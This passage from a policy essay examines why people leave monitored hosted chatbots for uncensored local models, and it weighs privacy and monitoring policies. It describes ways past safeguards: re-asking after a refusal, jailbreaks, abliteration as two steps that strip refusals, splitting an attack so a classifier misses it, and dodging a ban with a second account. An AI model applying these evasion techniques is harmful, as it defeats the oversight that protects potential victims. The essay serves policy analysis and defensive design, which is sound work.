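A lag in months doesn't translate directly into *c*, because closed models improve unevenly. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has observed came in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By September, an open-weight model had some of the same abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Barry also ranks GLM-5.3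 as the best open-weight model for hacking.

These figures overstate *c* for someone who can run only a small model on a laptop. Of the uncensored models and copies that 10a Labs found, 41% have only 3 to 8 billion parameters. A harmful user who wants a stronger model but can't afford the hardware has to rent a server from another company, which could keep records.

### Safeguards on a model anyone can download

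The refusals trained into an open-weight model are easy to get around. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI just asked again a few times. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The Claude result comes from a company testing its own product against simple attacks, so it isn't evidence that *d* is 1 for Claude.

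Users can also remove the refusals. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, describe a method called abliteration:

1. Find the direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing.
2. Remove that direction, so that the model can no longer represent it.

Abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse requests without retraining it. According to 10a Labs, this required some knowledge of the model's internals until late 2025, when a tool called Heretic reduced it to a single command.

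Developers have tried to make models resist such changes. One approach, unlearning, trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge, but *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better, especially for complex tasks such as weapons development. A user can't restore the missing knowledge just by removing refusals, so this approach lowers *c*. It is harder to apply to hacking, because the coding skills used in attacks are also useful to programmers.

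Deleting an uncensored model from one site does little once others have copied it, as with Civitai's banned image models. Three accounts were responsible for most of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs counted. One of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, but other accounts hold copies in several formats.

Hosted models can fail too. In developers' own tests of models released between April 2024 and July 2025, skilled attackers with ten attempts got past the safeguards about half the time, according to Bengio and colleagues. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, its chance of success would be about 7%. A provider that banned the attacker after three attempts would then cut the overall chance of success from 50% to 19%. Much of *d* may therefore come from noticing repeated attempts, which no provider can do for a local model. The benefit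 disappears if the attacker can open a new account after each ban.

### Criminals who use open or resold models

Some criminals use uncensored models. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 such models by tracing which ones people had built from other uncensored models or trained on harmful data. They checked a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. They also found 52 web applications that ran on such models and 32 related listings on three underground forums. The listings mostly concerned erotic roleplay, malicious code and hacking.

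Experienced forum members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, which are paid chatbots for criminals. This suggests that price was one motive and that many of these people were replacing a criminal subscription rather than ChatGPT. If so, they had already left monitored services or had never used them.

The study's larger numbers are weaker evidence of crime. One model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has over 19 million downloads, but it is a general-purpose model that its developer released without moderation, and most people presumably downloaded it for ordinary uses. Lin and colleagues also count erotic roleplay and storytelling among the criminal activities they study, although these are often legal between adults.

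In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Attackers were combining automated hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." An API lets software use a hosted model, and an illegal reseller sells that access without permission.

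A customer of such a reseller still uses a hosted model, with its refusals and classifiers. But the provider sees the reseller's account, so a ban may only send the customer to another reseller, and a police referral may identify the wrong person. Resold access therefore weakens some safeguards without reducing the quality of the model. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used resold access and how many used open models.

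The AI tools made attacks faster and more persistent at low cost, but the NCSC said they gave typical attackers no new capability. It also said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Fast automated attacks also leave many traces for defenders to find.

Older models are often good enough for attackers. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told Johnson that attackers using models such as DeepSeek's could easily overcome the safeguards and, if a model refused, start a new session. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker chose the target and told the model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the model had exploited a SQL injection flaw, a common weakness that lets an outsider send commands to a website's database.

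Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case of offenders preferring open-weight models. According to Bengio and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it with AI. This fits the calculation, because large hosted services block such images and report users who upload them. That means *d* should be high, so moving is worthwhile for the offender even if the local model is mediocre. Some of these people may never have tried a hosted service, though, so the finding doesn't show how many moved.

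### Offenders who stay on ChatGPT

Other serious offenders keep using hosted chatbots even when the provider tries to keep them out. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the Russian operators used VPNs, as did the Iranian ones, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

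The Russian operators ran a fake research center in Latin America and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread so widely that officials denied them. The Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place or republish nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Their AI-written social media comments attracted little attention.

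The campaigns probably didn't depend on ChatGPT. Much of the research center's published work came from local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The Russian accounts seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Such requests look like ordinary office work, so the model is unlikely to refuse them. The gain in freedom from moving, *F* in the choice rule, is therefore small.

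OpenAI similarly saw no sign that its model had given new offensive abilities to a group that used it for phishing and scripts. The group wanted fluent text with fewer language errors, and it wanted to write routine code faster. OpenAI has an interest in playing down how much its product helps criminals, but the finding is plausible because phishing emails mostly require good writing. With a small local model, the group would have lost some of that fluency.

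Legal exposure also gives such people little reason to leave. An operator in Russia or Iran has little to fear from an American subpoena, and losing an account may delay their work by only a few days. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists an influence operation called Stop News as "recidivist," so at least one group came back after OpenAI acted against it. The users most worried about courts may be people like the parent in the custody dispute, who have a home, a job and a case before a local judge.

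Refusals don't necessarily drive offenders away. ChatGPT refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports on other covert operations, which gave OpenAI evidence of a much larger effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI would not have had that evidence if the user had edited the reports with a local model.

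Hackers also use the leading hosted models. According to Lawfare, one hacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. Researchers at OALABS learned the details from a copy of the hacker's working files rather than from a provider's report. These attacks are evidence that *d* is well below 1 for a capable attacker, which helps explain why the hacker had not switched to an open model.

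Threat reports can't show what share of offenders stay on monitored services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams and four covert influence operations only because the people behind them used ChatGPT and got caught. Studies of uncensored models have the opposite bias, since they miss the offenders who stayed. Estimating the share would require knowing how many harmful users a provider missed, which the provider can't know.

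Monitoring can also help investigators outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp, then shared further leads with other companies and the authorities. If the scammers had used a local model to write their messages, WhatsApp might still have noticed the scammers, but OpenAI would have had no leads to share.

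### Tumbler Ridge and what a ban can do

OpenAI flagged the account of a future mass killer months before the attack but did not prevent it. In June 2025, its abuse detection identified Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for "furtherance of violent activities," according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities and decided not to (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI banned the account instead.

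On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life, according to DW. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

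The ban had not kept her off ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only when the police announced her name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). She had returned to ChatGPT even though uncensored models were freely available by then. In its statistics for 2025, OpenAI would presumably have counted the ban on her first account as a successful intervention. Banning an account does not always stop the user, so *d* is lower than the number of bans suggests.

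OpenAI said the conversations had not met its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. According to Seek Your Sounds, it also worried about reporting too many people, because officers turning up at a user's home can be distressing. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called for a national threshold for such reports.

The worry about false alarms is reasonable because attackers are rare. Suppose a service has a billion users and 1,000 of them are planning an attack. A detector that finds 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users would produce 900 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the people it flagged would be dangerous. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company needs people to read the flagged conversations, and why even careful readers will miss some attackers and mistake some harmless users for dangerous ones.

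In this case the software worked and people had reviewed the account, so better detection alone would not have helped. Reporting Van Rootselaar could have given the police eight months to investigate her, but it isn't known whether they would have found grounds to act or whether acting would have prevented the shooting. Reports sometimes work, as the arrest in Palm Beach County showed. If Van Rootselaar had used only a local model, OpenAI's employees would have had nothing to debate, and the police could have found her conversations only by searching her devices.

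### What harmless users lose

Monitoring is also meant to protect users from harming themselves. A hosted service can show a crisis line number when a user writes about suicide, and its staff can correct a dangerous kind of reply for every user at once. These protections matter to the many people who use chatbots for emotional support.

An ordinary local model may still suggest a crisis line, because its developer trained it to. But no separate system checks the conversation, and the developer can't correct a copy already on someone's laptop. The user would have to download a newer version, and someone in distress is unlikely to think of that.

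Uncensored models are riskier. Lin and colleagues list self-harm material among the harmful content people have produced with them. Abliteration removes refusals in general, so a person who chose an uncensored model for erotic stories also has a model that is more likely to answer questions about suicide methods. They may not realize this until they are in a crisis.

A hosted chatbot isn't always safer. Some Character.AI characters, for example, discouraged users from calling a crisis line. Some people may also talk more openly to a local model because no company can send the police to their door. For them, the alternative to an unmonitored chatbot may be telling nobody, and it isn't obvious which is worse.

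In most other conversations, such as one about a tax return, harmless users lose little when nobody is watching for misuse.

Harmless users can, however, help harmful ones by paying for better unmonitored models. Venice, which attracts many customers with its promise of privacy, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. Other people then published 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face, according to 10a Labs. At least one GitHub project that uses this model or Venice's API is a WormGPT clone.

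## Policies that protect chats and keep misuse monitoring

Lawmakers, courts and companies can slow a move to unmonitored models by removing a reason to leave hosted chatbots or by acting on the alternatives people switch to. Four questions apply to every proposal: which reason for leaving it removes, how much it reduces misuse monitoring, what evidence supports it, and how well it answers the strongest objection. Many proposals do little to remove a reason for leaving, because they limit what the company hands over but leave the user's own copy open to discovery.

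### A privilege for all chats

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) asked for conversations with AI to get the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer. Automated systems would still look for serious misuse, and human reviewers might see threats to someone's life, plans to harm others or signs of a massive cyberattack.

Unlike the other proposals, a privilege would stop an opponent in a lawsuit from demanding chats from the user. In the hypothetical divorce example, such demands accounted for $200 of the $202 in expected losses.

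There is little evidence that a privilege would keep people on hosted chatbots. The Supreme Court recognized one for psychotherapists in 1996, after nearly every state had adopted it and clinicians broadly agreed that treatment depends on confidentiality. Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, finds no comparable support for a chatbot privilege and points out that people already tell chatbots sensitive things without any protection. Only 25% of DuckDuckGo's respondents knew that chats could be subpoenaed, so most people have no fear of subpoenas for a privilege to relieve. Publicizing the law enough to reassure those who do know might also alert everyone else to the risk.

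Robbins's main objection is that "the law protects relationships, not functionalities." Lawyers can lose their licenses for betraying a client, but chatbots aren't licensed. Courts can order people to produce their diaries, even though diaries can be just as intimate as chats.

It is hard to justify hiding chats from a court while the provider reads them for training or advertising, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege*. OpenAI made its own case for such protection harder in August 2026, when it asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit on the ground that users had agreed that their prompts "may be disclosed to third parties," as MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports. A credible privilege might require making providers unable to read protected chats or legally barring them from doing so. Without an exception for safety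 checks, either approach would end human review and most searches for patterns.

People could also run awkward business plans through a chatbot to hide them from a court, a tactic the International Center for Law & Economics calls "privilege laundering." Sending an existing document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged, and judges could apply the same rule to chatbots. But that rule wouldn't cover plans that someone wrote in the chat from the start.

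### A privilege for legal and medical advice

Arizona's H.B. 2410, a narrower version, would have protected a conversation with AI if the same conversation with a human professional would have been privileged, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026). *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace* (Sievers, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, argued that people get good advice only if they can admit what they may have done wrong. The House passed the bill 53–4 in February 2026, but a Senate committee held it in March and it died in June, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

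The bill would have left judges to decide when a general chatbot is giving legal advice. Privacy scholar Peter Swire suggests considering protection only when a chatbot clearly announces that it is acting as a lawyer or doctor, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*. Robbins doubts that a "legal mode" would work because users could switch it on for anything they wanted to hide.

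Courts may be able to protect some chatbot conversations without a new law. Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, argue that attorney-client privilege already covers some confidential exchanges with people who aren't lawyers. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court asked whether an accountant's involvement was "necessary, or at least highly useful" for the client to consult the lawyer. It saw no difference between an interpreter the lawyer had hired and one the client had brought along. Under the same test, privilege might protect someone who used a chatbot to organize records before meeting a lawyer, but it often wouldn't protect someone who wanted a second opinion after the meeting.

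Roth and Wexler also think Judge Rakoff misread the work-product doctrine in *Heppner*, since the federal rules expressly cover documents a party prepares, with or without a lawyer. In a civil case, an opponent can overcome this protection by showing a substantial need for the documents. Roth and Wexler concede that Heppner might also have lost under the tests they consider correct.

In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) accept the outcome but object to Rakoff's use of Anthropic's privacy policy to decide whether the chats were confidential. They would instead ask what the user did to keep the material private. Their main concern is cost. A client who uses an AI translator could lose the privilege because of terms few people read, but would keep it by paying an interpreter $50 to $150 an hour.

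The New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege* distinguishes between training on chats and storing them, which a court might confuse. A model trained on one person's chat is very unlikely to repeat it to another user, but the company's log contains the chat word for word. The retention terms of the particular account therefore matter more than whether the company trains on chats.

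A court can also unintentionally push people toward local models. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado judge protected a self-represented litigant's AI-assisted work but barred the parties from putting confidential material into AI tools unless the tool's contract prohibits training on the material, prohibits unnecessary disclosure to others, and allows deletion. Consumer accounts often don't meet these requirements, though business accounts can. A local model avoids the problem because no provider receives the text.

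A narrow privilege would hardly reduce monitoring. Providers could keep scanning chats, and the privilege doesn't cover conversations that further a crime or fraud. It also doesn't block a valid warrant. In *United States v. Kim*, a federal court in New York rejected a privilege challenge to a warrant for a defendant's ChatGPT prompts in June 2026. After a seizure, a separate team or a court-appointed expert can remove privileged material before investigators read the rest. The underlying facts aren't privileged, so a lawyer in the custody dispute could still ask the parent under oath about drinking.

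Robbins objects that courts would have to work out the purpose of each chat after the fact. Roth and Wexler answer that the person claiming privilege bears the burden of proof, and that judges already make such decisions about accountants and consultants. That answer seems good enough for the courts, but it does little for users, because the parent can't know while typing whether a judge will later find the question necessary. The narrow privilege, though easier to defend than the broad one, is therefore less likely to change anyone's choice of chatbot.

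### Warrants and limits on bulk requests

A warrant rule addresses a different worry, that the government can read chats whenever it likes. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the Fourth Amendment already requires a warrant for chat logs. Stanford CIS (2026) finds the same requirement in the Stored Communications Act, the main federal law on data held by online services. OpenAI already requires a warrant before it hands over the text of chats, so a statute requiring one would change little there today. But it would bind companies with vaguer policies and prevent OpenAI from relaxing its own.

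The Supreme Court strengthened the argument for protecting chats on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find every device near a place at a certain time. The Court held 6 to 3 that people don't give up their privacy in location records "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The case wasn't about chatbots, but a chatbot conversation about an illness or a divorce can reveal at least as much as a location.

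The Court did not decide whether the geofence warrant itself was valid, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* explains. That leaves open how courts should treat warrants that ask a chatbot company who typed a given phrase. EFF wants companies to make three promises:

- to fight bulk orders in court
- to warn users before handing anything over
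- to publish how many demands they get, with bulk orders counted separately

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish counts of government requests and promise notice with exceptions.

A strict ban on searching by prompt would hinder some investigations of serious crimes. The known ChatGPT warrant of this kind came from an investigation into child sexual abuse sites. Stanford CIS (2025) considers it properly targeted because it covered only the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two long, specific replies. A warrant for everyone who asked about abortion pills would be much broader. Lawmakers could allow these searches only where investigators already have the exact text and good evidence that a suspect wrote it.

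None of this reduces the provider's own monitoring, as long as companies can still report emergencies. But the rule doesn't apply to private lawsuits, so it wouldn't help the parent in the custody dispute. It would mainly help people who fear surveillance, such as the women who worried about asking a chatbot about abortion. Those who suspect a secret government connection may not believe the law either.

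### Shorter retention with an exception for flagged chats

Robbins prefers short default retention to a privilege. Suppose someone has ten conversations a week for two years and never deletes any, so the company holds 1,040. If it deleted each one after 30 days, it would hold about 43. If it also flagged 1% and kept those for two years, it would hold about ten more, for a total of 53, which is roughly 95% fewer than 1,040.

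The default retention period matters because most people never change it. Temporary chats already have a short retention period, but users have to think to turn them on.

Exempting flagged chats from a 30-day deletion rule preserves much of the monitoring, but not all of it. OpenAI had flagged Van Rootselaar's first account eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so the exemption would have covered those chats. But the company discovered the second account only after the attack, when the rule would already have deleted any unflagged chats more than 30 days old.

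Many people would also object if the provider deleted their old conversations. Encrypting saved history, as Proton does for Lumo, would let users keep it, but then the provider couldn't search it for patterns of misuse.

A court order can also override any retention period, as happened with OpenAI users' chats in 2025. A retention law would need to limit judges' power to order companies to preserve the chats of people unconnected to a case.

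### Discovery orders that let fewer people read the chats

The newspapers suing OpenAI had a good statistical reason to want a large sample of chats, because a small one can't reliably measure rare copying. OpenAI's expert found 24 copied passages in 20 million chats. At that rate, a random sample of 1 million chats would contain 1.2 copied passages on average, and about 30% of such samples would contain none.

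Judges could keep the sample large but reduce the number of people who read it. A neutral expert could search the logs on the company's systems and hand over only the matches. The search might miss altered copies, so the publishers could help design it and test it on chats with known passages planted in them. Robbins also suggests redaction and private review by the judge, which courts already use for diaries and medical records.

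This would leave misuse monitoring intact and protect people who aren't involved in the lawsuit. It might not keep many of them from leaving, since ChatGPT kept growing throughout the dispute. The better argument for it is that millions of people shouldn't lose privacy over a copyright case if a narrower search can settle the same question.

### Monitoring with less stored text

Providers can detect some misuse without an archive that people can read. The simplest way is to check each request as it arrives:

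1. A classifier scores the prompt before the model answers.
2. Another classifier scores the reply as the model writes it.
3. If either score is too high, the system blocks or stops the reply.
4. The system deletes the text and, if the provider wants, adds one to a count of flags on the account.

Counting flags catches repeated attempts without storing what the user wrote. For example, a provider could suspend an account after three flags. But the count misses harm that someone spreads over many sessions. Suppose the system blocks and flags any request that scores above 0.8. An attacker could split a job into ten requests that score 0.2 each and never get a flag. The provider could add up the scores instead, but a nurse who asks ten questions about dangerous drug doses might reach the same total of 2.0.

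Aggregate analysis looks for patterns in many people's chats while hiding the individuals. Anthropic introduced a system called Clio for this in December 2024:

1. A model reads each conversation and notes features such as the topic.
2. Software groups similar conversations.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details.
4. The system drops groups that are too small, and analysts see only the summaries of the rest.

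Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation looked abusive. The rule that drops small groups protects people with unusual problems, but it also hides a lone attacker. The company must still keep conversations long enough for Clio to analyze them, so Clio reduces what staff read more than what the company holds. To act against anyone, the provider must also be able to trace a suspicious group back to its accounts, which removes some of the privacy.

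The third approach puts the misuse check inside sealed hardware:

1. The user's app confirms that the hardware is running the published misuse classifier, then sends it an encrypted prompt.
2. The hardware runs the model and the classifier, and compares the prompt with an encrypted history of earlier ones.
3. If it finds a problem, it sends the provider the account, the type of misuse and its severity, but not the words.

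The encrypted history lets this design detect an attack that someone has split into steps. But after an alert, staff see only a category and a severity score, so they can't tell a novelist from a murderer, and the police can do little with a report that contains none of the conversation. A provider could ask the user to unlock the conversation for an appeal, but someone planning an attack would refuse, and so might an innocent person with an embarrassing chat.

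| Type of misuse | Filter with a flag count | Aggregate analysis | Checks in sealed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request for bomb instructions | Can block it | Too slow | Can block it |
| 300 versions of a forbidden prompt | Can stop it after a few flags | May show it later | Can stop it after a few flags |
| An attack split into harmless-looking steps | Usually misses it | Finds it if many accounts do it | Can find it |
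| One person's growing threats | Judges each message alone | Misses it | Can flag it, but staff can't read it |

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's similar system still cover only business customers.

These methods help protect users from searches of the provider's records and from staff who read chats. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that companies could later weaken such safeguards, for business reasons or because a government told them to. An independent audit could catch an unannounced change, and so could an app that refuses to connect when the provider's running software no longer matches the published version.

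### Published thresholds for reports to the police

Users can't judge the risk of a police report unless they know what triggers one. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish general standards. OpenAI's, for example, refers to an "imminent and credible" risk to others. Altman wrote that if a user under 18 was thinking about suicide, OpenAI would try to reach the user's parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent.

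Governments mostly push for more reporting. Some state bills would make companies report on particular categories of user speech, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment*. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes.

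Fining companies only for missed cases would lead them to set the reporting threshold too low. Suppose a company pays $10 million if it fails to report someone who then attacks, and a needless report costs it $1,000 in staff time. On average, it saves money by reporting anyone with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking. Near that threshold, 9,999 out of 10,000 people reported would be harmless, and the company wouldn't bear the burden of a police visit to their homes.

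A better rule would make companies publish their threshold for reporting chats, the number of reports they make and how many of those led police to a real danger. Publishing the threshold could help offenders stay just below it, but "imminent and credible" describes a level of danger, so avoiding a few words won't hide a detailed plan. No study has tested whether clearer rules would keep worried users on hosted chatbots. The rules might reassure users that a question about an old crime doesn't trigger a report, but they might also alert some users for the first time that companies report chats.

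### Age checks that don't reveal identity

An age check doesn't have to tell a chatbot company who the user is:

1. A bank, phone company or government office that already knows the user's age puts a signed "over 18" credential on their phone.
2. The chatbot site asks for proof of age.
3. The phone sends a proof that the user holds a valid credential, without a name or birthdate.
4. The site checks the proof without contacting the issuer, so the issuer doesn't learn which site the user visited.

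This would remove the objection of the Character.AI user who refused to upload an ID to a chatbot site. It would also keep a driver's license out of the records a court can demand. But a teenager could still borrow a parent's phone, and some adults don't have a suitable document.

The design could also improve monitoring. If the phone created a different code for each site but always gave the same code to the same site, a chatbot company could recognize a user it had banned without learning their name. That would make it harder to evade a ban by opening a second account, as Van Rootselaar did. But all of a person's chats on one site would share a code, so anyone who identified the person from one chat would know the others were theirs too.

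The large companies have described more ordinary checks. In September 2025, Altman said OpenAI was building software to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. The company would treat users as minors when in doubt, he said, and might ask for ID in some countries. He called this a privacy compromise for adults but a "worthy tradeoff." Since July 2026, Anthropic has reserved the right to ask users to confirm their age or identity. If a service had 900 million adult users and its software mistook just 2% of them for teenagers, 18 million adults would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions meant for minors.

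Brown (2026) argues in *How a Bill Banning AI Companions for Kids* that banning AI companions for minors could spread ID checks across the internet. The CHATBOT Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would instead require "family accounts" that let parents control how their children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). This would avoid some checks on adults, but it would give teenagers who don't want their parents involved a reason to use other chatbots.

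### Adult content for verified adults

Content rules are the best-documented reason people move to unmonitored models, so relaxing them for adults could do more to prevent that move than any privacy reform. In the same September 2025 statement, Altman wrote that ChatGPT should flirt with adults who ask for it and help adults write fiction that depicts a suicide, but that it should do neither for teenagers.

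The company would keep its classifiers and crisis messages, and it could still ban users. A user who stayed on ChatGPT for a romance story would have no reason to install an uncensored model that answers questions about suicide methods.

Replika's return to erotic roleplay shows that a company can reverse such a rule, but not that the people who had left came back. The searches for Pornhub and its rivals are better evidence that people switch sites. But Pornhub mostly blocked visitors instead of checking their ages, so the searches can't show how many adults would accept an age check in return for access.

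The main objection is that intimate chatbots can make lonely people dependent, and that a large company would offer them to far more people than a niche site does. Adults who want these chatbots can already find them on sites with fewer safeguards, but ChatGPT would also put them in front of many people who have never looked for them. Limits on time spent chatting and on manipulative design would partly address the objection.

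### Duties on small companion sites

Restrictions on large services do less good if users can move to a site without them. California's SB 243 and a New York law require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to respond to suicidal users with crisis resources, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. An Arizona bill, H.B. 2311, would have fined operators $1,000 for each violation of their duties toward minors, up to $500,000. Google supported the bill and told lawmakers it already had all the required safeguards, so most of the burden would have fallen on smaller companies.

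Requiring companies to tell the truth about privacy is probably the easiest policy to justify, given Seewa's false promise of encryption. Robbins wants regulators to punish false claims of confidentiality as deceptive practices. This would not reduce misuse monitoring, and it would help people who moved to unmonitored models for privacy.

Enforcement is harder, because a state attorney general is unlikely to pursue a site as small as Seewa, especially one in Paris. The People-First Chatbot Act would allow lawsuits by individuals as well as by the Federal Trade Commission and the states, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that supports it. But few lawyers will sue a developer who has no money. Another federal bill, from Elizabeth Warren and Mary Gay Scanlon, would extend protections to health and location data that people give to AI services, according to eWeek's *US Lawmakers Seek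 Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026).

Pornography laws set a discouraging precedent, since searches rose for a site that ignored them. Payment companies, advertisers and the firms that rent out models can put pressure on a foreign site more easily than a court can. For example, payment companies made Civitai ban AI models of real people. They could demand basic age checks and crisis messages in the same way, but they are not accountable to voters and might cut off lawful adult sites to avoid trouble.

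### The accounts that repackage uncensored models

Many people make uncensored models, but a few accounts do much of the repackaging for ordinary computers. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had produced uncensored models, 61% of which had published only one. A single account, mradermacher, made 2,905 of the 8,164 repackaged copies, or 36%. It takes requests from users and had about 3,000 public discussions. Another account, Triangle104, made 936.

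Removing the three largest accounts would take down 4,205 copies but leave 3,959 others and the 3,471 originals. The originals matter most because anyone who has one can make a new copy with largely automatic software.

Copies of Triangle104's models still exist even though its Hugging Face account is gone. 10a Labs does not say how many of the 936 are still available, and nobody has measured whether fewer people find them.

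A ban would also harm ordinary users. One of the three largest accounts has converted more than 26,000 models, and uncensored ones are a small part of its work. Some uncensored models have legitimate uses, such as fiction and security testing. If the people who repackage them moved to private channels, researchers would lose the public records they need for a census like this one.

Restricting Ollama's library might do more, since many developers get their uncensored models there. If Ollama stopped listing the Dolphin family, new users would need a few more steps to get it, which might stop a curious teenager. It wouldn't stop a criminal with some skill, and copies already downloaded would keep working.

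### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Push it reduces | Monitoring it costs | Evidence that it would work | Strongest objection, and the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege for all chats | Legal exposure, including discovery from the user | Little with safety exceptions, a lot without | Very weak | Hides evidence and invites laundering; exceptions help only partly |
| Privilege for legal and medical advice | Part of legal exposure | Almost none | Weak for behavior, better as law | Hard to define; courts already apply similar tests |
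| Warrant rule and limits on bulk requests | Fear of government searches | None by the provider | Weak, since OpenAI already requires warrants | Could block good investigations; allow narrow searches for known text |
| Shorter retention, except for flagged chats | Exposure through the provider | Old chats that nobody flagged | Certain to cut stored text, untested on behavior | Users want their history; encrypt it |
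| Narrower discovery orders | Strangers reading chats in unrelated lawsuits | None | Little sign that such orders drove users away | Opponents can't trust the search; use a neutral expert |
| Filters with a flag count | Exposure through the provider | Harm spread over harmless-looking requests | Single-exchange checks already run without storage | Blind to context; combine with other methods |
| Aggregate analysis | Staff reading chats | Lone offenders | One known success against spam | Still needs the text for a time; delete it afterwards |
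| Misuse checks in sealed hardware | Exposure through the provider | Human review | Early systems for businesses | Unfair or useless alerts; let users unlock a chat to appeal |
| Published reporting thresholds | Fear of unpredictable police reports | Little | None on behavior | Helps offenders stay below the line; describe danger, not keywords |
| Age checks without identity | Fear of handing over ID | None, and could make bans stronger | Objections from users, but no trial | Teenagers can borrow a phone; no check is perfect |
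| Adult content for verified adults | Content rules | None | Good on the push, weak on the remedy | Dependence; limit manipulative design |
| Duties on small sites | None, but makes moving less harmful | None, and could add some | Weak, since some sites ignore such laws | Developers are out of reach; use payment companies |
| Action against repackaging accounts | None, but makes moving harder | Public records of uncensored models | Copies survive; effect on use unmeasured | Easy to repackage again; extra steps still deter casual users |
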